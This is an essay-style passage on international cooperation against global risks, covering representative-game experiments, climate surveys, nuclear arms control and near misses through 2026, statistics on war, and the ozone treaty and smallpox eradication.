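Countries negotiate through officials who have to satisfy people at home. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied this by dividing groups of 18 into six "countries" of three. One member of each country played the collective-risk game with all three members' money while the other two watched. Each group played three games, and countries could replace their representatives between games.

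In the first game, 5 of 15 groups reached the target, compared with 9 of 15 when six people played for themselves. The researchers had picked the first representatives at random, so selfish people were no more likely than others to get the job. Acting on behalf of others seems to have been enough to make representatives give less. Elections then made matters somewhat worse. The representatives whom voters kept after the first game had contributed less than those they replaced, and in 34 of 42 cases a selfish representative who won re-election stayed selfish. But players who promised to be fair mostly voted for others who promised the same.

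Results nevertheless improved with practice. The number of groups in which fair representatives made up for what the selfish ones withheld rose from 4 in the first game to 10 in the third. The selfish countries came out ahead, but most groups avoided the loss. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary bargaining, because an unfair agreement can still prevent a disaster, but less so for existential risks, where negotiators may have to succeed the first time.

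### From students to states

The share of laboratory groups that succeed depends on the prices and risks the experimenter chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often states will succeed. Lowering the target, for example, would let more groups succeed. Comparisons between conditions apply better to states because they isolate a cause. If a threshold is known only within a wide range, students have less incentive to contribute, and so would a finance ministry that cared about the same payoffs.

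Tiny stakes and small groups limit these games less than critics often suggest. Larger stakes would raise what a player can lose in the disaster, but also what a player can save by cheating, so it is hard to predict how they would change behaviour. Groups of six or ten are arguably too small to represent the world on climate change, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of countries may be able to build the most dangerous new technologies.

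A far more serious limitation is that the players were not rivals outside the game. A player who holds back €2 cannot use it to take what the others have. A state that secretly keeps a banned weapon might be able to use it to take what its rivals have, so they have to fear cheating as well as resent it. The players also had perfect verification, because a screen showed them exactly what everyone had given, and nobody doubted the experimenter's account of the danger. States have to build their own means of verification and often lack an account of the danger that everyone trusts. Half the groups in the original game failed even with both advantages and no enemies, so the experiments give little reason to expect rival states to cooperate without inspections.

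### What people say they would accept

Surveys can reach far more people than laboratory experiments, but respondents usually have no real money at stake. For the largest survey on cooperation over climate change, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) used interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. On average, respondents guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would give the 1 per cent, and people guessed too low in every country.

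Many people cooperate only if they expect others to, as the voting experiment showed, so this pessimism could be holding back people who are willing to act. In a separate experiment with American adults, the same team found that telling people how many others act on climate change made them give more to a climate charity. But the gap could also mean that fewer people would pay than say they would, since saying yes to an interviewer is free. If people were guessing how many of their neighbours would actually pay, 43 per cent may be the better estimate.

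Two Swiss referendums suggest that cost strongly affects voters' support for climate policy. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of voters rejected a climate law that included new charges on motor fuel and air tickets. Two years later, 59 per cent approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead. The two votes also differed in other ways.

After a survey of about 40,000 people in 20 countries had found majorities for several global climate policies, Adrien Fabre and colleagues (2025) questioned 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States about one plan in detail, including its cost. The plan would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to emit and divide the revenue equally among all adults. The researchers told American respondents that a typical person in their country would lose $85 a month. About three quarters of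 Europeans and just over half of Americans still supported the plan. The researchers found no sign that people were hiding their real views to seem generous. However, nobody had to pay the $85, and no party had campaigned against the plan, so these figures are better read as initial support, which could fall if a government tried to adopt it.

Support for a world government depends heavily on how it is described. The political scientists Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli (2024) surveyed people in 17 countries and randomly varied the description. Support was higher when the question described the government as democratic, or limited it to global problems and left national matters to national governments. With such descriptions, majorities in most of the countries were in favour. This is some evidence against Niebuhr's view that the world has too little sense of community for the idea to get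 started, though people who support a world government in a survey might not obey a tax ruling made by foreigners. Americans were among the most skeptical. A world government could hardly function without the United States, so majority support elsewhere does not make one much more feasible.

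## Nuclear restraint since 1945: wisdom, deterrence or luck

For eight decades rival states have had the weapons to destroy one another, with no world government to restrain them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Harari said at TED that many people in the late 1940s and 1950s expected the Cold War to end in a nuclear catastrophe. It did not, and he called this the best example of humanity rising to the challenge of a new technology.

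He made three claims: that no nuclear war occurred, that many countries "took out war from their political toolkit", and that nuclear weapons were perhaps the most important reason why international violence declined. The absence of nuclear war is a fact, though wisdom is only one possible explanation for it. The second claim is also fair. France and Germany fought each other three times between 1870 and 1945, and neither now plans for a fourth war. But Germany and most of the other countries that gave up war have never had their own nuclear weapons, so the third claim needs separate evidence.

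### What the rivals agreed to

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove missiles it had secretly placed there. During the crisis, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's first long settlement offer. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. It was cheap and gave neither side an advantage, so neither had a reason to cheat.

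The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Underground tests are hard to distinguish from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered two or three, and the treaty left underground tests legal. Radioactive fallout declined, but both superpowers kept testing underground and adapting their arsenals to new missiles.

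In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to prevent this. The five states that had already tested a weapon could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return could receive help with civilian nuclear energy. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Nine states have nuclear weapons: the original five, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

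*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If so, the superpowers' restraint required little wisdom beyond recognizing their own interests. It was harder to get so many weaker states to accept a treaty that let only five countries have nuclear weapons.

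The superpowers also limited their own weapons, starting with the SALT I agreements of 1972. One of these restricted missile defences, so each side could be confident that it could retaliate and had less reason to build more missiles or strike first. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* describes what followed. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A year later, in Reykjavik, they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence. A 1987 treaty nevertheless abolished a whole category of missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons.

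*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of warheads worldwide fell 83 per cent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026.

| Country | Warheads, start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 |
| United States | 5,042 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
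| North Korea | 60 |

Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall in nuclear stockpiles happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, although officials often credit arms control agreements for it. Some of the largest cuts involved no treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, with no inspections. START I's inspections made it safer to cut long-range weapons, but better relations probably caused both the treaties and much of the disarmament.

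The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, expects the total to start rising too. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

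### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

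The next day the Kremlin said Russia and the United States had agreed that arms talks needed to start quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries also restored a dialogue between senior military officers that had been suspended since 2021. Almost eight months later the arms talks had still not begun. Putin's spokesman said they would take a long time because the subject was so complex, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

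On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

The unequal size of the arsenals makes a three-way treaty difficult. China argues that it has far fewer warheads than the other two. A common limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would not constrain China, which has only 620 in total and keeps most of them in storage. A limit low enough to constrain China would require enormous cuts from the other two. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. Each demand is reasonable for the state making it, but together they have left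 the two largest arsenals without limits.

The NPT remains in force, but its members are finding it harder to agree. They review the treaty every few years at a conference whose final document needs everyone's consent. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, ended without a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies a sentence about Iran as an important reason. The United States insisted on saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had also removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

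This was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, and the conference's president called it "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a narrower problem and argues that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 it was a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. Because decisions must be unanimous, one such dispute can block agreement on everything else. But the treaty still binds its members after a failed conference, and none has left since North Korea did.

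### Deterrence, taboo and luck

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, starting a nuclear war would have been suicidal. Deterrence would explain why nuclear-armed states have never fought a large war with each other. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025, but the fighting stayed limited each time. Deterrence has been less reliable against weaker opponents. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably already had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

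Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral norm against using the weapons helped restrain American leaders in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Part of her evidence is that some of these leaders resented the norm. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to break down the distinction people drew between nuclear and other weapons, which suggests that the distinction constrained him.

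American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, including a lack of suitable targets and concern about how allies would react. The public's attachment to the norm looks weak. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve, even when the strike would kill two million Iranian civilians. The scenario was hypothetical, but a president who broke the taboo might not face the outcry that Tannenwald's argument implies.

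The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas emphasises luck, arguing that on some occasions the means of controlling nuclear weapons failed, or had no bearing on the outcome, and that catastrophe was avoided for reasons nobody had planned. If people credit good management for these escapes, they will be too confident about the next crisis. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, also came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

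These explanations are compatible because they apply to different dangers. Deterrence and the taboo give leaders reasons not to order an attack, but they don't ensure that an exhausted officer will interpret a signal correctly.

### Two near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. One of the most famous happened on 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers had found the Soviet submarine B-59 and were dropping small practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what these charges meant, but the message does not seem to have reached the crew. B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the temperature inside had risen above 45°C. It also carried a nuclear torpedo, which the destroyers' crews did not know.

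Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. The popular version, in which two officers voted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused, goes beyond Orlov's account. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. In 1997, Arkhipov described a danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close by, which the captain could have mistaken for an attack.

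Even if the story is accurate, a nuclear war would have required several further steps. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that the crew would fire, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would reply with nuclear weapons, and a 50 per cent chance that the exchange would then become general. The chance of a general nuclear war would have been 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, which is still an appalling risk for a single afternoon. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why a terrifying event need not have been one man's decision away from destroying the world.

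The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 also came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. He had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real.

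The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported the satellite warning as a false alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than the five missiles reported, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

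Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Petrov's superiors would have waited for other evidence before retaliating, so a wrong report from him would probably not have started a war. The Soviet system had radar as a separate source of information, but the officers on B-59 had none. They could all hear the same explosions and had no way to ask Moscow what was happening.

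Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani examined 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the British research institute Chatham House. They concluded that the risk had been higher than generally believed, and that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster by following their own judgement instead of the rules. The report strongly supports the argument about luck, but it is not independent evidence for Pelopidas's view because he co-wrote it.

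A more optimistic reader could conclude from the same 13 cases that the safeguards work, but both readings have limits. If each incident had independently carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the chance of surviving all 13 would have been about 0.5 per cent, so it is unlikely that every incident was that dangerous. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance, the world would have survived them all about half the time, so its survival is compatible with each incident having been a serious risk. The list is also incomplete, because governments keep many of their accidents secret.

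### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

The same test can be applied to the long record of peace, without deciding how dangerous any particular incident was. If the annual risk is constant, as in the earlier calculation of standing risk, the chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 92 per cent at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, 45 per cent at 1 per cent, about 9 per cent at 3 per cent and below 2 per cent at 5 per cent.

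Eighty years without nuclear war are good evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent or more, but weak evidence against 1 per cent. Someone who thought in 1945 that the annual risk was equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent should now give the lower figure a 67 per cent chance of being right, up from only 50 per cent, because eighty years without nuclear war are about twice as likely under it. A risk of 1 per cent a year would still make nuclear war more likely than not within the next 70 years.

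The risk was surely not the same every year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the lower figure is right and the risk in each of the other 79 years was only 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through all 80 years was 45 per cent, the same as with a steady annual risk of 1 per cent. The record therefore fits a world that is always somewhat dangerous as well as it fits one that is fairly safe except in rare crises. If the danger is concentrated in crises, much of the benefit of policy would come from preventing the next one or managing it better.

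### The view of the survivors

Survival is also hard to learn from, because if a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone looking back would see a past without one, however high the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of distortion an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but fewer people would be around to look back. Suppose 1,000 worlds each face a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war every year for 80 years. About 87 of them avoid it and 913 do not. If each war leaves a tenth as many people as an intact world has, the 913 damaged worlds have about as many people as 91 intact ones. Nearly half of all the people who look back therefore see a history without nuclear war, although fewer than one world in ten avoided it.

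| Annual risk | Worlds that avoid nuclear war for 80 years | People looking back who see a peaceful record, if war leaves one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 9 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 14 per cent |

A peaceful record is five times as likely at a risk of 1 per cent as at 3 per cent if we count worlds, but less than twice as likely if we count people. People can therefore infer much less from it about which risk they have been running.

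Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right. If 1,000 worlds with a risk of 1 per cent existed alongside the 1,000 with a risk of 3 per cent, about five times as many people would see a peaceful record in the safer worlds, because more of those worlds would survive intact. Someone who could equally be any of these people can treat the peaceful record as evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie gave a similar example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and lives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have noticed any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose.

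Whichever side is right, the problem barely affects smaller uses of nuclear weapons. If a government had dropped one bomb on an enemy army in 1965, nearly everyone would have survived to remember it. No government has done so in 80 years, which is real evidence of restraint. But it is only indirect evidence about the chance of a war between the countries with the largest arsenals, since such a war might begin by mistake.

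### Has war declined, and did nuclear weapons cause it?

Harari's remaining claim is that nuclear weapons made the world less violent. The best-known case for a decline in violence is Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker, a psychologist, argued that people have become less likely to die violently over the centuries, and that the great powers have been unusually peaceful with one another since the Second World War.

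The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether that peace could be due to chance. In a 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he found that the historical pattern fits a process in which wars begin at random and vary hugely in size, with a few causing most of the deaths. Under such a process, long gaps between the largest wars are normal. If a war on the scale of the two world wars came once in 60 years on average, a gap of 80 years or more would occur about 26 per cent of the time. Clauset estimated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern.

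The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to measuring war by deaths as a share of the world's population. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he looked separately at how often states start using force and how deadly their wars become. States started conflicts at a lower rate after the Cold War, but he found no long decline before that and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into enormous ones.

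Neither result proves that nothing has changed, because a test that needs more than a century of further peace to detect an improvement could easily miss a real one. Pinker discussed the randomness of wars in his book and did not claim that another great war was impossible. The disagreement is mainly about how much confidence the peace since 1945 should give people. Clauset and Braumoeller have the stronger case on rare, enormous wars, which matter most for existential risk.

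Recent figures have also made the optimistic view harder to hold. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that 13 of them were wars, with more than 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023 according to bianet's *Devletler arası çatışmalar 1946’dan bu yana en yüksek seviyede*. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024. Since 1989, only 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, and 2022 have been deadlier.

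There are many more states than in 1946, so some increase in the number of conflicts is unsurprising. Conflict deaths in 2025 amounted to about 3 in every 100,000 people. The Second World War killed roughly 500 in every 100,000 each year, though that estimate includes famine and disease. Suicide still kills more people than war, as Harari remarked, and the World Health Organization puts suicides at more than 700,000 a year. The world remains far less violent than it was in the early 1940s, but violence has increased over the past decade.

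Even if war has declined, it is hard to credit nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that they were essentially irrelevant, because the memory of the Second World War and the prospect of another would have kept the superpowers from fighting anyway. Pinker also doubts that nuclear weapons explain the peace, and gives more weight to changes such as democracy, trade and international organisations. Seven of the eight conflicts between states in WKNO's list for 2025 involved at least one nuclear-armed state, the exception being the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia. Nuclear weapons clearly do not make their owners peaceful. They may even make limited fighting seem safer, if each side trusts the other to stop short of a nuclear exchange.

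Nuclear weapons may have prevented a third world war, which is the strongest form of Harari's claim, though we cannot know how the Cold War would have gone without them. Even if they did, fewer wars would not necessarily mean fewer deaths in the long run. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2 per cent chance each year of a great-power war that killed 50 million people, and that with them there would be a 0.5 per cent chance of one that killed two billion. The average toll would be one million deaths a year without the weapons and ten million with them. Yet the nuclear-armed world would have a 67 per cent chance of going 80 years without such a war, compared with 20 per cent for the other. Its people would probably see a long peace and might well conclude that the weapons had made them safer.

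## Two successes: the ozone layer and smallpox

The nuclear record is hard to interpret because nobody knows how great the danger was or how much good judgement helped to avert it. Scientists could measure the dangers of ozone thinning and smallpox far better, and governments dealt with both.

### From a theory to a treaty

The ozone layer lies mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. For decades manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, spray cans and foams because these chemicals are cheap, do not burn and are not very poisonous. They also hardly react with anything near the ground, so they stay in the air for a very long time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was the problem. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where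 ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second step unchanged and starts again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Americans soon bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of CFCs, disputed the theory. The European Community, which had large CFC exporters, accepted only modest limits, and other uses of CFCs kept growing.

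In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and consultation but not to cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third in about a decade, which nobody had predicted. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

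In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and research aircraft were still flying through it that month to collect the decisive measurements. Within a year DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and governments then tightened the treaty twice.

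| Year | Rich countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Research, no limits | Research, no limits |
| 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998 | Ten more years to comply |
| 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 | End it by 2010, with payments |
| 1992 | End CFC use by 1996 | No change |

The Montreal Protocol's 1987 target was far too weak, since stratospheric chlorine would have kept rising under it. But the protocol made the error fairly easy to correct. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, and the decision binds the states that voted against it. So far they have always agreed without a vote. The protocol is a partial exception to the rule that governments have no mechanism for correcting a mistake they all make together.

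The parties later used the treaty to limit climate change as well. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, rich countries agreed to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and most other countries agreed to cut them by 80 per cent by 2045. Unlike a tighter schedule, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. WMO, the UN's weather agency, reported in a bulletin that 164 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment.

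### Trade, substitutes and payments

Protecting the ozone layer depended on the combined efforts of all countries, so each had a reason to leave the work to others. Cuts in one place could also have moved production elsewhere. If American and European factories had stopped making CFCs, for example, factories in a country outside the treaty could have taken over their customers.

The Montreal Protocol used trade limits to discourage countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from outsiders, and after a few years they could not sell CFCs to them either, or import from them refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. A state that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and export markets. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so the group was large enough from the start for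 exclusion to hurt.

The United States had strong reasons to act even without the threat. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. If the country had cut CFCs on its own, without a treaty, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on the value placed on a life and on deaths far in the future. But even if the $1.4 trillion estimate were fifty times too high, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

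Producers also had a reason to change sides. CFCs were old products that many firms could make, while DuPont and a few others were well placed to develop substitutes. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal, so a ban would create a market for substitutes. Once American producers expected limits at home, they preferred limits that also applied to their foreign competitors.

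China and India were harder to persuade. Few of their people owned a refrigerator yet, and both governments wanted to change that cheaply. They pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and refused to join without help. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries the extra cost of switching. It would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

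Some invented figures illustrate how these measures worked together. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a poor country 10 and the ozone this saves is worth only 2 to it, so it stays out of the treaty. If trade limits would cost it 5 as an outsider, it gains 7 by joining, still less than the cost of 10. A payment of 4 raises the gain to 11, and it joins. If better substitutes cut the cost of switching to 6, the trade limits are enough without a payment. So each measure reduced the need for the others, and the donors paid less than they would have if money had been the only inducement.

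Donors still contribute. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, or about $230 million a year for the entire world. Of the total, $360 million is new money.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have ended 99.5 per cent of their production and use of the chemicals. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because it still contains CFCs emitted decades ago. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances above the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

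Those dates may be too early. American government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) announces a new UN assessment, with the full report due at the end of the year.

One concern is that the treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) gives the paper's main figures: feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6 per cent escapes, and recovery in the middle latitudes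 could come seven years later, in about 2073. The UN's date is much earlier, 2040, probably because one estimate tracks ozone itself and the other tracks the chemicals that destroy it. The parties to the treaty postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

A single year's ozone hole is not good evidence for or against recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next year's hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues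 (2025) instead looked for the pattern of ozone changes, across altitudes and months, that a decline in these chemicals should produce. They concluded with high statistical confidence that the decline was the main cause of the recovery.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which emissions of these chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two thirds of its ozone, and the midday sun in a city like Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. CFCs also trap heat, so the treaty has helped the climate. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

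The simulation exaggerates the treaty's effect because it assumes that people would have kept using more CFCs even as the ozone layer thinned and skin cancer became more common. Many governments would almost certainly have acted at some point. It would be fairer to compare the treaty with later, less complete bans, though even a delay of ten or twenty years would have done serious harm, because the gases last for fifty years or more.

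### Tracing illegal CFC-11

Since 2010 all countries have been barred, with small exemptions, from making CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues reported that its concentration had been falling more slowly than expected since 2012. They attributed this to new emissions, which they estimated had raised the total by about a quarter.

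Global average concentrations could not show where the emissions came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, contacted foam makers in China, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the chemical. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues confirmed much of this with measurements from South Korea and Japan, where concentrations jumped when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers used computer models to trace the air back along its path, and attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase.

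Verification worked, but slowly, as the first increase was discovered only after about six years. The violation delayed recovery only slightly because the damage from CFCs builds up over decades. The known cheats were private firms whose government had promised to stop them, so the episode doesn't show what the parties would have done about a large state determined to break the treaty.

Nobody has traced the rest of the increase with the same confidence, partly because large industrial regions have no monitoring station nearby. The parties discussed new stations in November 2026 but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also have to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than governments' reports can account for.

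### How the smallpox campaign worked

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught its main form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccine had existed since 1796, and by the 1950s Europe and North America had largely eliminated the disease. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox worldwide. The WHO's members agreed in 1959, but they gave the effort little money because the organisation was already trying to eradicate malaria.

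By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing and smallpox was still common in Africa, Asia and Brazil. An intensified smallpox programme began in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. By his account, its budget had passed by two votes. He also recalled that the WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, thought eradication impossible and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame if it failed. That year an estimated 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox, and 31 countries still had the disease.

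At first the plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each population against smallpox. If a patient would infect five people when nobody is immune, making four in five people immune reduces that to one on average, and the outbreak stops growing. But the people vaccinators missed often lived close together, so the virus could survive in a country that had met the target.

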